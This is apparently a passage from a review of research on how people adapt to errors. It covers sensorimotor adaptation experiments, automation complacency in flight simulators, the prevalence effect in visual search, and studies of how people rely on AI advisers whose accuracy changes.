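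Another experiment tested whether sensitivity could rise for one error and fall for another in the same people. Sixteen participants pressed against a sensor to match a target force. The experimenters first added disturbances of 8 newtons that kept switching direction, and later a disturbance of +4 newtons that came and went slowly. Afterwards, people corrected less for an error of +8 newtons than they had at the start, and more for an error of −4. They had never faced a −4 disturbance, and had made −4 errors only when the +4 disturbance disappeared after they had learned to counter it. If they had just become tired or careless, they should have corrected less for both errors.

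### Variable distortions and automatic correction

Albert and colleagues extended the idea in 2021 with experiments described in *Perturbation Variability Does Not Influence Implicit Sensorimotor Adaptation* (Wang, Avraham and colleagues, 2024). Participants steered a cursor rotated by 30 degrees. The rotation was constant for some participants and varied from reach to reach for others, with a standard deviation of 12 degrees. Automatic adaptation was consistently weaker when the rotation varied.

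Albert and colleagues attributed this to the memory of errors. A constant rotation produces errors of similar size, so the gains in sensitivity accumulate at that size. If the rotation varies, the gains are spread over many error sizes, and sensitivity to any one of them rises only a little.

Wang and colleagues think sensitivity needn't change with experience. Their explanation relies on automatic corrections levelling off once errors get large. Kim, Morehead and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant errors reveal limitations in motor correction*, found that larger errors produced larger corrections only up to about 6 degrees.

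People can learn different amounts from errors of the same average size, even if they all follow the same fixed rule for correcting them. Suppose people correct a fifth of any error up to 7.5 degrees, and correct every larger error by 1.5 degrees. Someone who always misses by 7.5 degrees corrects by 1.5 degrees each time. Someone who alternates between misses of 2.5 and 12.5 degrees has the same average error, but corrects by 0.5 and 1.5 degrees. That averages 1 degree, so the second person learns a third less per attempt.

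The two explanations make different predictions if all the errors fall in a range where the correction changes linearly with the error. Small and large errors then balance out, so the fixed-rule explanation predicts that variability makes no difference, while the memory-of-errors explanation still predicts that it does. Wang and colleagues tested this with a false cursor that doesn't respond to the hand, so they could control every error. In Albert and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the errors shrank as people adapted.

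| Experiment | Constant condition | Variable condition | Automatic adaptation when variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albert and colleagues | 30° rotation | Average 30°, standard deviation 12° | Weaker |
| Wang and colleagues, first | 12° offset | Average 12°, standard deviation 12° | Weaker |
| Wang and colleagues, second | 30° offset | Evenly spread from 15° to 45° | No difference |

A fixed rule predicts both results with the false cursor. In the second experiment, the data favoured no difference over a difference by about four to one.

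Wang and colleagues also reanalyzed two earlier studies in which the errors had come in random order. They picked out pairs of nearly equal errors with one other reach in between. In both studies, people responded no differently to the second error of the pair when the reach in between had gone the same way as the first.

Albert and Shadmehr (2022), in *Perturbation variance suppresses error sensitivity in the implicit learning system*, had already replied to an early version of this argument. Among errors of the same size, they still found much lower sensitivity when the rotation varied than when it was constant. They accepted that error size matters too, and proposed a hybrid model in which people start with something like the fixed rule and then adjust it from experience.

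Wang and colleagues answered that this comparison is unreliable. When they simulated people whose sensitivity was the same in both conditions, ordinary variation in reaching movements alone made it look higher in the constant condition. They also fitted the hybrid model to their own two experiments, and it worked best with the part that adjusts sensitivity switched off.

The variability effect itself seems solid. *A software tool for at-home measurement of sensorimotor adaptation* (Jang, Shadmehr and Albert, 2023) reports that people using their own computers at home behaved much like people in the laboratory, including when the rotation varied. But both sides expect that result, so repeating it doesn't help to choose between them.

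For automatic correction, Wang and colleagues have the stronger case, because they ran an experiment for which the two explanations predict different results. Their case isn't conclusive, because that experiment used errors of 15 degrees or more, and in one of their experiments Herzfeld and colleagues had found that sensitivity changed mostly for small, common errors and not reliably for the largest ones. The reanalysis included smaller errors, but it could detect only the effect of the previous error, and a memory that builds up over hundreds of reaches might barely show from one reach to the next.

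Deliberate correction may account for part of the original finding. The people in the first experiment by Herzfeld and colleagues were trying to reach their targets, so they could have compensated on purpose. Avraham and colleagues compared rotations that drifted by 5 degrees at a time with rotations that jumped at random. Sixteen people tried to hit the target with the cursor, and their error sensitivity was 0.25 with random rotations and 0.42 with drifting ones. Another 15 were told about the rotation and asked to ignore the cursor. Their sensitivity was 0.11 and 0.15, which wasn't a reliable difference. So people responded more strongly to errors with a steady cause, but mainly when they were free to do so deliberately.

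### Errors that come from having adapted

Aftereffects are errors too. In *Experience of After-Effect of Memory Update Reduces Sensitivity to Errors*, Tanamachi, Izawa and colleagues (2021) asked whether experiencing aftereffects changes how people respond to the original disturbance.

Twenty people held a robot handle and made 10-centimetre reaches, in ten cycles of 13. Each cycle began with a probe, in which the robot pushed the hand about 5 centimetres off course. Five reaches in the channel followed. For the last five reaches of the cycle, ten people moved freely, so they could see and feel their aftereffect. The other ten stayed in the channel, which hid the aftereffect. On the first of those last five reaches, the free group veered by 1.3 centimetres on average and the channel group by less than 0.2.

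Over the ten cycles, error sensitivity fell in the people who experienced aftereffects but stayed the same in those who didn't. Both groups encountered the same disturbance equally often and learned to push back against it, so learning to correct wasn't enough on its own to lower their sensitivity.

This is a small study with a fragile result. The difference in trend between the groups only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.048). When Tanamachi and colleagues compared the groups on each probe separately, at most one difference met the stricter threshold they had set for multiple comparisons. Sensitivity is hard to estimate from a single probe because it is calculated by dividing by the error, so a very small error gives an absurdly large answer.

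People who experienced aftereffects also had a less consistent history of errors, because an aftereffect goes in the opposite direction to the error that the push causes. About 64 percent of their errors went the same way as the one before, compared with 77 percent in the channel group. The memory of errors could therefore explain why the aftereffect group ended up less sensitive. It doesn't explain as well why sensitivity didn't rise in either group, since most errors in both groups went the same way as the one before. Tanamachi and colleagues suggest, though they didn't test it, that errors are unpleasant and that the brain learns less from the push in order to avoid the aftereffect.

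### After a long run without errors

People who rely on a good assistant mostly see correct output, so the effect of an error-free history may matter more to them than the effect of repeated errors. Avraham and Ivry (2025) studied how such a history affects automatic correction, again with a false cursor, in *Interference Underlies Attenuation upon Relearning in Sensorimotor Adaptation*.

In the first experiment, 44 people adapted to the cursor, returned to normal and then used the same cursor again. Their aftereffect was about 3.5 degrees smaller the second time. The reduction seemed to come from the feedback they saw in between, much of which was accurate, rather than from lower sensitivity to a familiar error. When another 44 people saw no cursor in between, their second aftereffect was almost exactly as large as their first.

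In an experiment with 60 people, Avraham and Ivry then varied how much accurate feedback people got at each target before they first saw the false cursor. Some targets had 5 rounds of accurate feedback, some had 45 and some had 85. People adapted less at targets where they had had more rounds, with a difference of about 3 degrees between 5 rounds and 85. Avraham and Ivry think that the memory of the accurate cursor competes with what people learn from the false one. If so, people can respond less to an error even though their underlying error sensitivity hasn't changed. The participants probably didn't notice any of this, since in an earlier study with the same procedure as the first experiment, no participant reported being aware that their movements had changed.

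This conflicts with another result from Herzfeld and colleagues, whose participants adapted faster the second time they met a 30-degree rotation. The researchers attributed this to a memory of errors, partly because people who were first introduced to the rotation gradually, and so never made the large errors that a sudden start causes, were no faster the second time. Avraham and Ivry think that people who speed up are mostly remembering a strategy that worked.

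Success can also reduce deliberate correction. In *Successful reinforcement history suppresses explicit and implicit error corrections* (Buggeln, Muscara and colleagues, 2026), 40 people reached for a target without seeing their hand and expected a small reward for each hit. The experimenters decided most of the rewards by chance, with a 20 percent probability for half of the participants and 80 percent for the rest. Occasionally they showed a dot a fixed distance to one side of the target, as if the person had missed. The group rewarded more often made smaller corrections, whereas it should have made larger ones if surprise makes people correct more.

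Another 40 people did the same task but were told to aim straight at the target and ignore the dot. The two reward rates made no difference in this group, so a long history of success seems to reduce the corrections people make on purpose. In a third experiment, a reward given on the same reach as the error did shrink the automatic correction.

Of these experiments, this one is probably the most like using an AI assistant, because a user who changes how they work after a bad answer usually does so deliberately. The successful group may have been right to correct less, since one miss after many apparent hits is weak evidence that anything needs to change. They may also have noticed the miss, because the dot was in plain view and they still made some correction. Likewise, a user who carries on as before after a bad answer may have seen that it was bad.

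The claim that adapting dulls sensitivity to errors is therefore too simple. If the memory of errors applied to AI assistants, the pattern of faults would matter more than how long someone had used the assistant. A user whose assistant always drops the last row of a table should correct for it more and more readily, while one whose assistant sometimes drops a row and sometimes repeats one should learn less from each mistake. These experiments haven't tested that, and they couldn't show which user would be more likely to spot the next bad table.

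## Monitoring automation that rarely fails

People who point, reach or grasp soon see or feel how far off they were. Someone who supervises a machine may do nothing until it fails, so researchers have no correction to measure and instead measure whether the person notices the failure. Psychologists studied this in aviation, where NASA's incident-reporting system already used "complacency" to describe pilots who stopped being vigilant because they wrongly assumed all was well. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they called the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Research on how people supervise AI grew out of experiments like theirs.

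### Engine gauges in a flight simulator

In two experiments, 40 people used a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They kept a target centred with a joystick and kept two fuel tanks at the right level by switching pumps on and off, while a computer monitored the engine gauges. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the main experiment, with 24 people, in more detail.

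Sixteen times in every ten minutes, the pointer on one of four gauges shifted away from its normal position. If the computer caught the malfunction, a red light came on and the computer fixed it within four seconds. If the computer missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to spot the pointer and press a key. The experimenters told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but warned them that the computer wasn't completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

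| Condition | Malfunctions the computer missed in each ten minutes | Total over the first 100 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability | 2 of 16 | 20 |
| Constant, low reliability | 7 of 16 | 70 |
| Variable reliability | 2 and 7 in turn | 45 |

Half of the people in the constant condition had the more reliable computer and half had the less reliable one, so they also had 45 failures to catch on average. Both groups had caught most malfunctions in practice sessions without the computer's help.

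During the first ten minutes with the computer, the two groups didn't differ reliably. In every later block, people with the variable computer caught reliably more of its failures. After 40 minutes they were catching over 80 percent, while people with a constant computer still caught few. In the 1993 paper, Parasuraman and colleagues wrote that the gap became substantial at about 20 minutes. In the last 20 minutes of the experiment, the computer no longer caught anything. The constant group then improved but still did worse than the variable group.

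In the simulator, the gap between the groups grew largely because the variable group improved. The constant group did badly from early on and stayed there, rather than gradually noticing less. This only partly resembles the grasping experiment, in which people got worse at judging a constant mismatch but not a changing one.

### Attention that goes elsewhere

When people had nothing to do except watch the gauges, they caught nearly all of the failures, and it made no difference whether the computer's reliability varied. So they could see a shifted pointer and knew what it meant. People in the main experiment probably missed failures because they weren't looking at the gauges.

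Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, also explain complacency by where people direct their attention when several tasks compete for it. They connect it with automation bias, in which people relying on a decision aid overlook problems it didn't flag or act on its wrong recommendations. Their review found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice didn't cure it. Training and instructions didn't prevent automation bias either, and it affected teams as well as individuals.

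The 1992 report uses an idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer to explain why a constant computer draws attention away more than a variable one with the same average performance. Langer argued that people settle on a view of a device when they first encounter it and stop questioning that view if the device keeps behaving the same way. They can't form a stable view of a computer that is good for ten minutes and poor for the next ten. This explanation fits the results, which Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted from it, but they didn't measure what people believed about the computer.

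Doing a task by hand doesn't always make its faults easier to notice. *Is Something Wrong?*, a review of research on failure detection, describes a 1977 experiment by Ephrath and Curry in which pilots missed failures only on the axis they were flying manually. They may have been too busy to notice. They may also have corrected for the fault without realising it, as people did when a dot moved too far and they drew smaller circles to compensate.

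### Ten minutes of manual control

If people miss failures because they have stopped looking, giving them the task back for a while might get them looking again. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this over three 30-minute sessions with the same three kinds of task. Everyone caught few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. One group then took over monitoring the engine gauges for ten minutes. In another group, only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard took over. The computer monitored the gauges throughout for everyone else.

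Both groups that had a manual period caught more failures once automation resumed than they had before the manual period. Morrison (1993), in *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, summarises an earlier study that also used 40 minutes of automation, ten of manual control and another 40 of automation. People noticed fewer faults the longer the automation ran. After the manual period, their detection rate returned to about its starting level, then declined again at essentially the same rate. The ten minutes of manual control therefore seem to have restored people's monitoring without slowing its later decline.

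This decline is better evidence of a gradual change than the comparison of constant and variable reliability. But it doesn't show that people had adapted the way prism wearers do. Ten minutes of manual work could have reminded them what a malfunction looks like, or made them pay attention to the gauges again.

The benefit may also depend on timing. In *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, Jones (2007) gave people repeated manual periods of only five minutes, separated by about 20 minutes of automation. People caught more malfunctions during the manual periods, but the improvement didn't carry over to the automated periods. Five minutes may be too short, but the experiment also had 54 students spread over six conditions, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

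### Bainbridge's ironies

The simulator participants had only just learned to watch the gauges themselves, but someone supervising automation at work may not have done the job by hand for years. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had already argued that automating a process takes away the practice people need to supervise it. She was writing about chemical plants and power stations, where operators watch an automatic controller and take over if something goes wrong.

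She starts from the fact that skills fade when people don't use them. An experienced operator who has only monitored the process for a long time may now control it like an inexperienced one. If they take over and the process starts to swing, they can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or their own control is clumsy. They also need more skill than usual when they take over, because something is probably already wrong.

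Operators also forget knowledge they rarely use. They learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge thought that the automated systems of her time relied on the skills of people who had once run the plants by hand, and that later operators would never have had those skills. She concluded that the most successful systems, where operators rarely have to intervene, may need the most investment in training.

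Some of her points apply even to operators whose skills have not declined. Someone who controls a plant by hand knows its current state, and in some plants operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to learn it. A supervisor who must step in suddenly lacks that knowledge. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it, until the fault grows too large. The machine adapts rather than the supervisor, who sees the small error that remains, much like the prism wearer whose pointing is almost accurate.

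Companies install automatic control because it outperforms the operator, then ask the operator to check it. A person can't follow every calculation at the computer's speed, so they can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge considers this an impossible job if the company installed the computer because human judgement isn't good enough for the task.

This argument comes from experience in industry and has few measurements behind it. In another experiment in the 1992 report, 18 people alternated between ten minutes of doing all three simulator tasks and ten minutes with one task automated, four times over. They showed no reliable loss of skill when they took a task back. But nobody would expect a skill to fade in ten minutes, so this is little evidence about someone who has relied on a machine for years.

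### When checking less makes sense

Checking a reliable machine as often as an unreliable one wastes time and may make a person's other work worse, so "complacency" is not always a fault. Bainbridge mentions an experiment by Ephrath in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

Suppose an assistant's answer is wrong with probability p. A check costs c and catches a share h of the errors, and each error that gets through costs L. Ignoring false alarms, checking is worthwhile when

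p · h · L > c

For example, a user's assistant might sometimes leave out the last row of a table. Checking a table takes 2 minutes and catches 80 percent of these omissions, and each one missed takes an hour to sort out later.

| Tables with an error | Expected cost without checking | Expected cost with checking |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12 minutes | 2 + 2.4 = 4.4 minutes |
| 5% | 3 minutes | 2 + 0.6 = 2.6 minutes |
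| 2% | 1.2 minutes | 2 + 0.24 = 2.24 minutes |

Checking is worthwhile only if more than about 4.2 percent of tables are faulty. At 2 percent, the user does better to skip checking and accept an occasional error. If an uncaught error wasted ten hours instead, the expected time lost per table at 2 percent would be 12 minutes without checking and 4.4 minutes with it. Whether to check therefore depends on how much time an error wastes as well as how reliable the assistant is.

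The user also has to know the error rate, and checking less makes it harder to know. Suppose 10 of every 100 tables are faulty and the user opens only 20. On average, 2 of those will be faulty and the user will find 1.6 of them. Someone who remembers finding one or two errors in 100 tables, but forgets that they never opened 80, will put the error rate at about 1.6 percent and stop checking altogether. At the actual rate of 10 percent, checking every table would take 2 minutes per table and save an average of 4.8.

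A sensible trade-off probably doesn't fully explain how people in the simulator behaved. In the constant condition, those whose computer missed 7 of 16 malfunctions had much more reason to watch the gauges than those whose computer missed 2, yet the two subgroups didn't differ reliably. If people in the constant condition had been saving their attention for the joystick and fuel tasks, we would also expect them to have done better at those tasks than people in the variable condition, but they didn't. Still, the subgroups were small, and without a penalty for each missed failure, it is hard to say how much checking would have been right.

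### Rare errors are easier to miss

A better assistant makes fewer errors, and that alone could make the remaining ones harder to catch. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed that people searching for a target miss it more often when targets are rare, which researchers call the prevalence effect. When targets appear in a tenth of searches or fewer, untrained people can miss 40 percent or more of them, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

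The effect can also be large outside the laboratory. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes Mitroff and Biggs's data from a game in which players search luggage for illegal items. Players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise.

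A hospital study avoided that problem by using the same images twice. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a screening service's normal work over nine months, and the radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. When six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12 percent. Since the images were the same, the difference came from the setting. The rarity of cancer in normal screening is the obvious explanation, though radiologists may also look harder when they know they are in a study.

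People seem to miss rare targets for more than one reason. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that when targets are rare, people usually find fewer of them and also raise fewer false alarms. This suggests that they want more evidence before they say "target" and give up the search sooner. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many misses were hasty responses that people could correct when given the chance. Haste is a less likely explanation for radiologists' misses, because radiologists don't make a diagnosis by pressing a button as fast as they can.

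Wanting more evidence is partly reasonable. Take the reviewer from the first section, whose discrimination in January was a d′ of 2.1, and suppose she minds a missed fault exactly as much as a false alarm. To make the fewest mistakes overall, she should set her criterion at

c = ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

where p is now the share of changes that are faulty. At 20 percent, c is 0.66 and she catches 65 percent of the faults. At 2 percent, c is 1.85 and she catches 21 percent. She can tell good code from bad exactly as well as before. In 1,000 changes, the number of faults she misses falls from about 70 to 16, because there are far fewer to begin with. A falling catch rate can therefore accompany a safer result, at least if the remaining faults are no more serious than the old ones. If a missed fault were ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion would be lower, but her catch rate would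 still drop from 93 to 62 percent.

The prevalence effect is therefore an alternative explanation to adaptation. Suppose an assistant improves over six months, and a reviewer ends up catching a smaller share of its errors. She may have got used to its faults, or she may be missing errors because they are now rare, as any newcomer would. To test this, an experimenter could have a newcomer and a long-term user check the same work, so that both face the same error rate. If only rarity matters, they should soon do about equally well.

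The rarity of errors also affects whether checking is worthwhile. If only 5 percent of tables have an error, a user who catches 80 percent of the errors should check. But if rarity lowers the user's catch rate to 40 percent, they can expect to lose 3.8 minutes with checking and 3 minutes without it, so they would be right to stop.

In the simulator, the average number of failures was the same in the constant and variable conditions, so average rarity can't explain the gap between them. But the variable schedule had bursts of frequent failures. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven ways to reduce the prevalence effect, and only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare targets. Those bursts also led to more false alarms, so people may mainly have become more willing to say "target". Something similar could have helped the variable group, who also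 got feedback because their gauges returned to normal as soon as they pressed the right key. But people whose computer always missed 7 of 16 malfunctions did no better than those whose computer missed 2, which is hard to explain by frequency alone.

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. In prevalence-induced concept change, people widen their idea of a target as clear examples become scarce, and start to include borderline cases they would once have passed over. A code reviewer whose assistant no longer makes serious mistakes might begin to flag untidy variable names. Cox studied whether feedback helps determine which of the two effects appears. This matters for AI assistants because their users often get no reliable feedback on the errors they miss.

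## Advisers that become unreliable

The flight simulator's automation did nothing when it missed a fault. An AI assistant gives an answer every time, right or wrong, and the user has to decide whether to accept it. If the answers are good for a while and then get worse, the user needs to notice and rely on them less.

### Chess advice that got worse

In *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) gave 30 chess puzzles to 100 people who knew the rules. For each puzzle, players chose a move, saw an AI's suggestion and then made a final move (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence*). They learned whether the final move was advantageous and gained or lost five points, but they got no feedback on their first choice.

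A good suggestion was the best move according to the chess program Stockfish, and a bad one was the seventh-best, which was always disadvantageous. For half of the players, 80 percent of the suggestions in the first 20 puzzles were good, but only 20 percent in the last ten were. The other half got the mostly bad suggestions first.

Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed the data to see how the first group coped with the drop.

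| Puzzles | Good suggestions | Good final moves |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 20 | 80% | 69.6% |
| 21 to 25 | 20% | 20.8% |
| 26 to 30 | 20% | 32.8% |

After puzzle 20, the first moves that players made before seeing a suggestion didn't differ reliably between the two groups, so tiredness or fading chess skill can't explain the collapse.

Few players recovered. Of the 48 whose earlier accuracy was high enough to serve as a baseline, only 8.3 percent (four people) got back to at least 90 percent of it in the last five puzzles. That sounds bleak, but the baseline came from a period of good advice, and a rough calculation suggests that most players couldn't have matched it without that advice. Let f be the share of suggestions that players took, and u their accuracy when they made a different move. If both stayed the same after the drop, and players took good and bad suggestions equally often, then

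0.8f + (1 − f)u = 0.696

0.2f + (1 − f)u = 0.208

This gives f = 0.81 and u = 0.24. Because the players' own moves were usually wrong, even players who took every good suggestion and rejected every bad one would have been right only 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.24 = 39 percent of the time after the drop. They needed 63 percent to reach 90 percent of the average baseline. The 32.8 percent they achieved at the end may have been close to the best they could do.

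The collapse in accuracy alone can't show whether players were still taking the AI's bad advice or had merely lost a good adviser. By this calculation, if they had ignored the AI completely from puzzle 21, their own moves would have been right about 24 percent of the time, close to the 20.8 percent they managed in the next five puzzles.

The original study provides better evidence of misplaced reliance. Chong and colleagues found that players' confidence in themselves, rather than in the AI, determined whether they took a suggestion. Players often blamed themselves for bad results and so kept relying on a poor AI.

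The feedback may have encouraged this. A player who took a suggestion and lost points could tell that the suggestion was bad, but not whether their own first move would have been better. A player who rejected a suggestion learned only whether their own move was right. If players' own moves were right about a quarter of the time, those who stopped listening to the AI would mostly have learned that their moves were wrong.

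The players had everything they needed on the board, and they presumably looked at it. Of the three ways of missing an error, this was probably a lack of skill, and one they had never had rather than one they had lost. The experiment also doesn't show whether 20 puzzles with a good adviser made people slower to notice a bad one. One could test this by comparing their reliance just after the drop with the other group's reliance in its first few puzzles, when it met the poor adviser with no history. Liu instead uses the second group as a control for the direction of the change.

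### An adviser that was always wrong

The chess players learned the result of every move, but people who ask a chatbot for advice often don't find out whether it was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments that tested how much this matters.

In the first, 123 students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The researchers had instructed GPT-4.5 to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could. In the first four conversations it argued for the right answer every time, half of the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth it always disagreed with the student, and the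 researchers recorded whether the student switched to its answer.

These students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the second experiment, 128 students did the same without learning the answers. The third randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not, and its last question was the one each student had earlier answered correctly with the most confidence. The table shows how often the adviser persuaded the student in the last conversation. For the third experiment, it includes only students who had full conversations.

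| Last question | Feedback | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least confident (experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Least confident (experiment 2) | No | 90% | 89% |
| Most confident (experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Most confident (experiment 3) | No | 38% | 48% |

The adviser's record made a large difference to how persuasive it was, but only with feedback. Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong all four times was as persuasive as one that had been right every time. The gap in favour of the bad adviser in the last row is small enough to be due to chance.

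The design partly explains this. In the first four conversations, each student had initially been right about two questions and wrong about two, so an adviser that was always right and one that was always wrong each agreed with them twice and disagreed twice. Students therefore couldn't judge an adviser by how often it agreed with them. In earlier studies, people did learn to tell good human advisers from bad ones without feedback, but Jones and colleagues point out that those people had clues these students lacked. In one study, the advisers estimated the dates of historical events, and a wild guess is easy to spot. In another, people came to trust advisers who confidently agreed with them, which works if people are usually right.

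Students also weren't wary at first. In the second experiment, the adviser was about as persuasive in the first conversation as in later ones. Feedback therefore mostly had to lower students' trust. In the first experiment, the always-wrong adviser persuaded 56 percent of the students it disagreed with in the first conversation and 35 percent in the fourth.

In the third experiment, some students saw only a hint, a line stating the supposed answer without reasons. Across all conditions, these hints persuaded 17 percent of students in the last round, while conversations with the adviser persuaded 42 percent. Feedback mattered for the hints too. With feedback, hints from a source that had always been right persuaded 25 percent of students, and hints from one that had always been wrong persuaded 6 percent. Without feedback, the figures were 19 and 16 percent.

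The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, and everyone who received advice got feedback. GPT-5 persuaded 90 percent of people after a perfect record and 55 percent after being right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51 and 45 percent, which isn't a reliable difference. So people can respond strongly to an AI's record once they know that record.

### What people already knew

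People who were surer of their own answer were less likely to be persuaded to change it. In the second and third experiments, each additional ten points of confidence reduced the odds of persuasion by about 24 percent. The table shows the same pattern across experiments. Without feedback, the always-wrong adviser persuaded 89 percent of students about the question they were least sure of, but 48 percent about the one they were surest of.

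Confidence also helped students tell true claims from false ones. The first conversation of the second experiment was about a question they felt sure of. The adviser persuaded 88 percent of the students it disagreed with when it argued for the right answer, and 54 percent when it argued for the wrong one. In the last conversation, about a question they were unsure of, whether the adviser was right made no difference to how often it persuaded them. People's own knowledge can apparently reveal some of the errors that feedback would otherwise reveal.

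Students resisted some of the bad adviser's false claims early on, but in the last conversation they trusted it as much as other students trusted theirs. When asked afterwards how often the adviser had been wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7, students in the second experiment gave the always-wrong adviser 4.0 and the always-right one 3.0. Some students seem to have noticed a problem with the always-wrong adviser without relying on it any less.

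These experiments probably exaggerate how helpless people are. The researchers chose questions that people tend to get wrong, and students initially answered about 49 percent correctly, no better than guessing. A programmer or doctor working in their own field has more knowledge to check advice against. Four conversations also give people little experience with an assistant, and few real assistants are wrong every time.

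Experience doesn't fully protect people from wrong advice, though. Liu also reanalysed two studies in which people judged 24 cases, first alone and then with AI advice that was wrong in five of them. In a study of 244 people judging art, accuracy on those five cases fell from 51.2 to 34.0 percent after they saw the advice. In a study of 223 people with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology, it fell from 51.0 to 43.9 percent. Accuracy fell less in the dermatology group, but the tasks were too different for a fair comparison.

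In the art study, people who did better when the advice was wrong tended to do worse when it was right (a correlation of −0.42). They seem to have differed more in their criterion for rejecting advice than in their ability to discriminate good advice from bad. Some were readier to reject any advice, which helped them only when the AI was wrong.

### Revising slowly and not revising at all

People may not change their minds about an AI even after feedback on its answers. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people did ten tasks in each of three areas: grammar, travel planning and questions about images. For each task, they saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it and learned whether it was right. They then rated how likely the AI was to be right in future, from 0 to 100.

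The researchers compared these ratings with a standard rule for learning from successes and failures:

p = (S · p₀ + c) / (S + c + f)

Here p₀ is the person's starting estimate of the AI's accuracy, c is the number of correct answers since then, and f is the number of wrong ones. S is the number of observations the starting estimate counts as. For example, someone who starts at 70 percent with S = 10 should lower their estimate to 7/11, or about 64 percent, after one wrong answer.

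On average, people's ratings moved about half as far as the rule prescribes (a slope of 0.49). In 67.3 percent of the 7,200 trials, the rating didn't move at all. In the remaining trials, the slope was 0.95, close to the full amount. The average doesn't by itself show that people learn slowly, because someone who drops by three points whenever the rule prescribes a six-point drop has the same average as someone who drops by six points half of the time and doesn't move the rest of the time.

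Selecting only the trials with a change is bound to make the changes look larger, so the figure of 0.95 doesn't show that people learn almost perfectly once they start. Biswas and colleagues also warn that people may change their beliefs without changing their ratings, because they round their answers, get bored with the slider or don't bother to report a small change.

Some people never changed their rating during any of the tasks. Their ratings differed from the AI's actual accuracy by an average of 29.5 points at both the start and the end. For everyone else, the average difference shrank from 30.5 to 21.1 points. The people who never changed their rating had seen feedback that was just as surprising, so they also had reason to change it.

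When an assistant deteriorates, someone who revises their rating of it slowly will eventually reach an accurate one if the feedback continues, but more of the same feedback may do nothing for someone who doesn't revise at all. Larger surprises made people more likely to change their rating, so a summary of the assistant's last 50 answers might prompt a change where single mistakes don't, but this reanalysis didn't test that.

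Even a person who follows the rule exactly can be very slow to notice a drop in an AI's accuracy, because the rule assumes that accuracy never changes. The table shows what would happen if an assistant's accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent. The first two users apply the rule, starting from an estimate of 70 percent with S = 10, and differ only in how long they used the assistant before the drop. The third starts from an estimate of 80 percent and corrects a fifth of each error in it, like the prism wearer in the first section.

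| Answers since the drop | Follows the rule, 20 earlier answers | Follows the rule, 200 earlier answers | Corrects a fifth each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 69% | 78% | 40% |
| 10 | 63% | 77% | 26% |
| 50 | 41% | 68% | 20% |

After 50 mostly wrong answers, the second user still thinks the assistant is right two thirds of the time. This user has counted every error correctly, but a long good record outweighs recent evidence for anyone who doesn't consider that the assistant might have changed. The third user adjusts much faster, but would also overreact to a few unlucky errors from an assistant that hadn't got worse. The table contains only calculations, and real users may resemble any of the three, or none.

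### Errors that people can see

When people can plainly see an assistant's errors, they use it less. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 American adults each saw ten attempts by an AI to draw a diagram from a written description. Each result appeared next to the intended diagram, and participants afterwards got a summary of how often the AI had failed. They then bid for the chance to use the AI themselves, earning 50 cents for each diagram it got right.

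People who had seen one error in ten bid 27 cents on average, those who had seen three bid 24 cents and those who had seen five bid 21 cents. This 6-cent decline is reliable but quite small. If people had expected the AI to keep failing at the same rate, and had cared only about their average winnings, the chance would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents, a decline of 20 cents. The bids needn't match these values exactly, because people now had to write the description themselves and may have doubted that they could do it well.

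Average bids did not differ reliably between errors in simple diagrams (23 cents) and errors in complicated ones (25 cents). Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy tasks to put people off more. If users don't draw stronger conclusions from such failures, one of the more obvious warnings that an assistant has deteriorated may have less effect than hoped.

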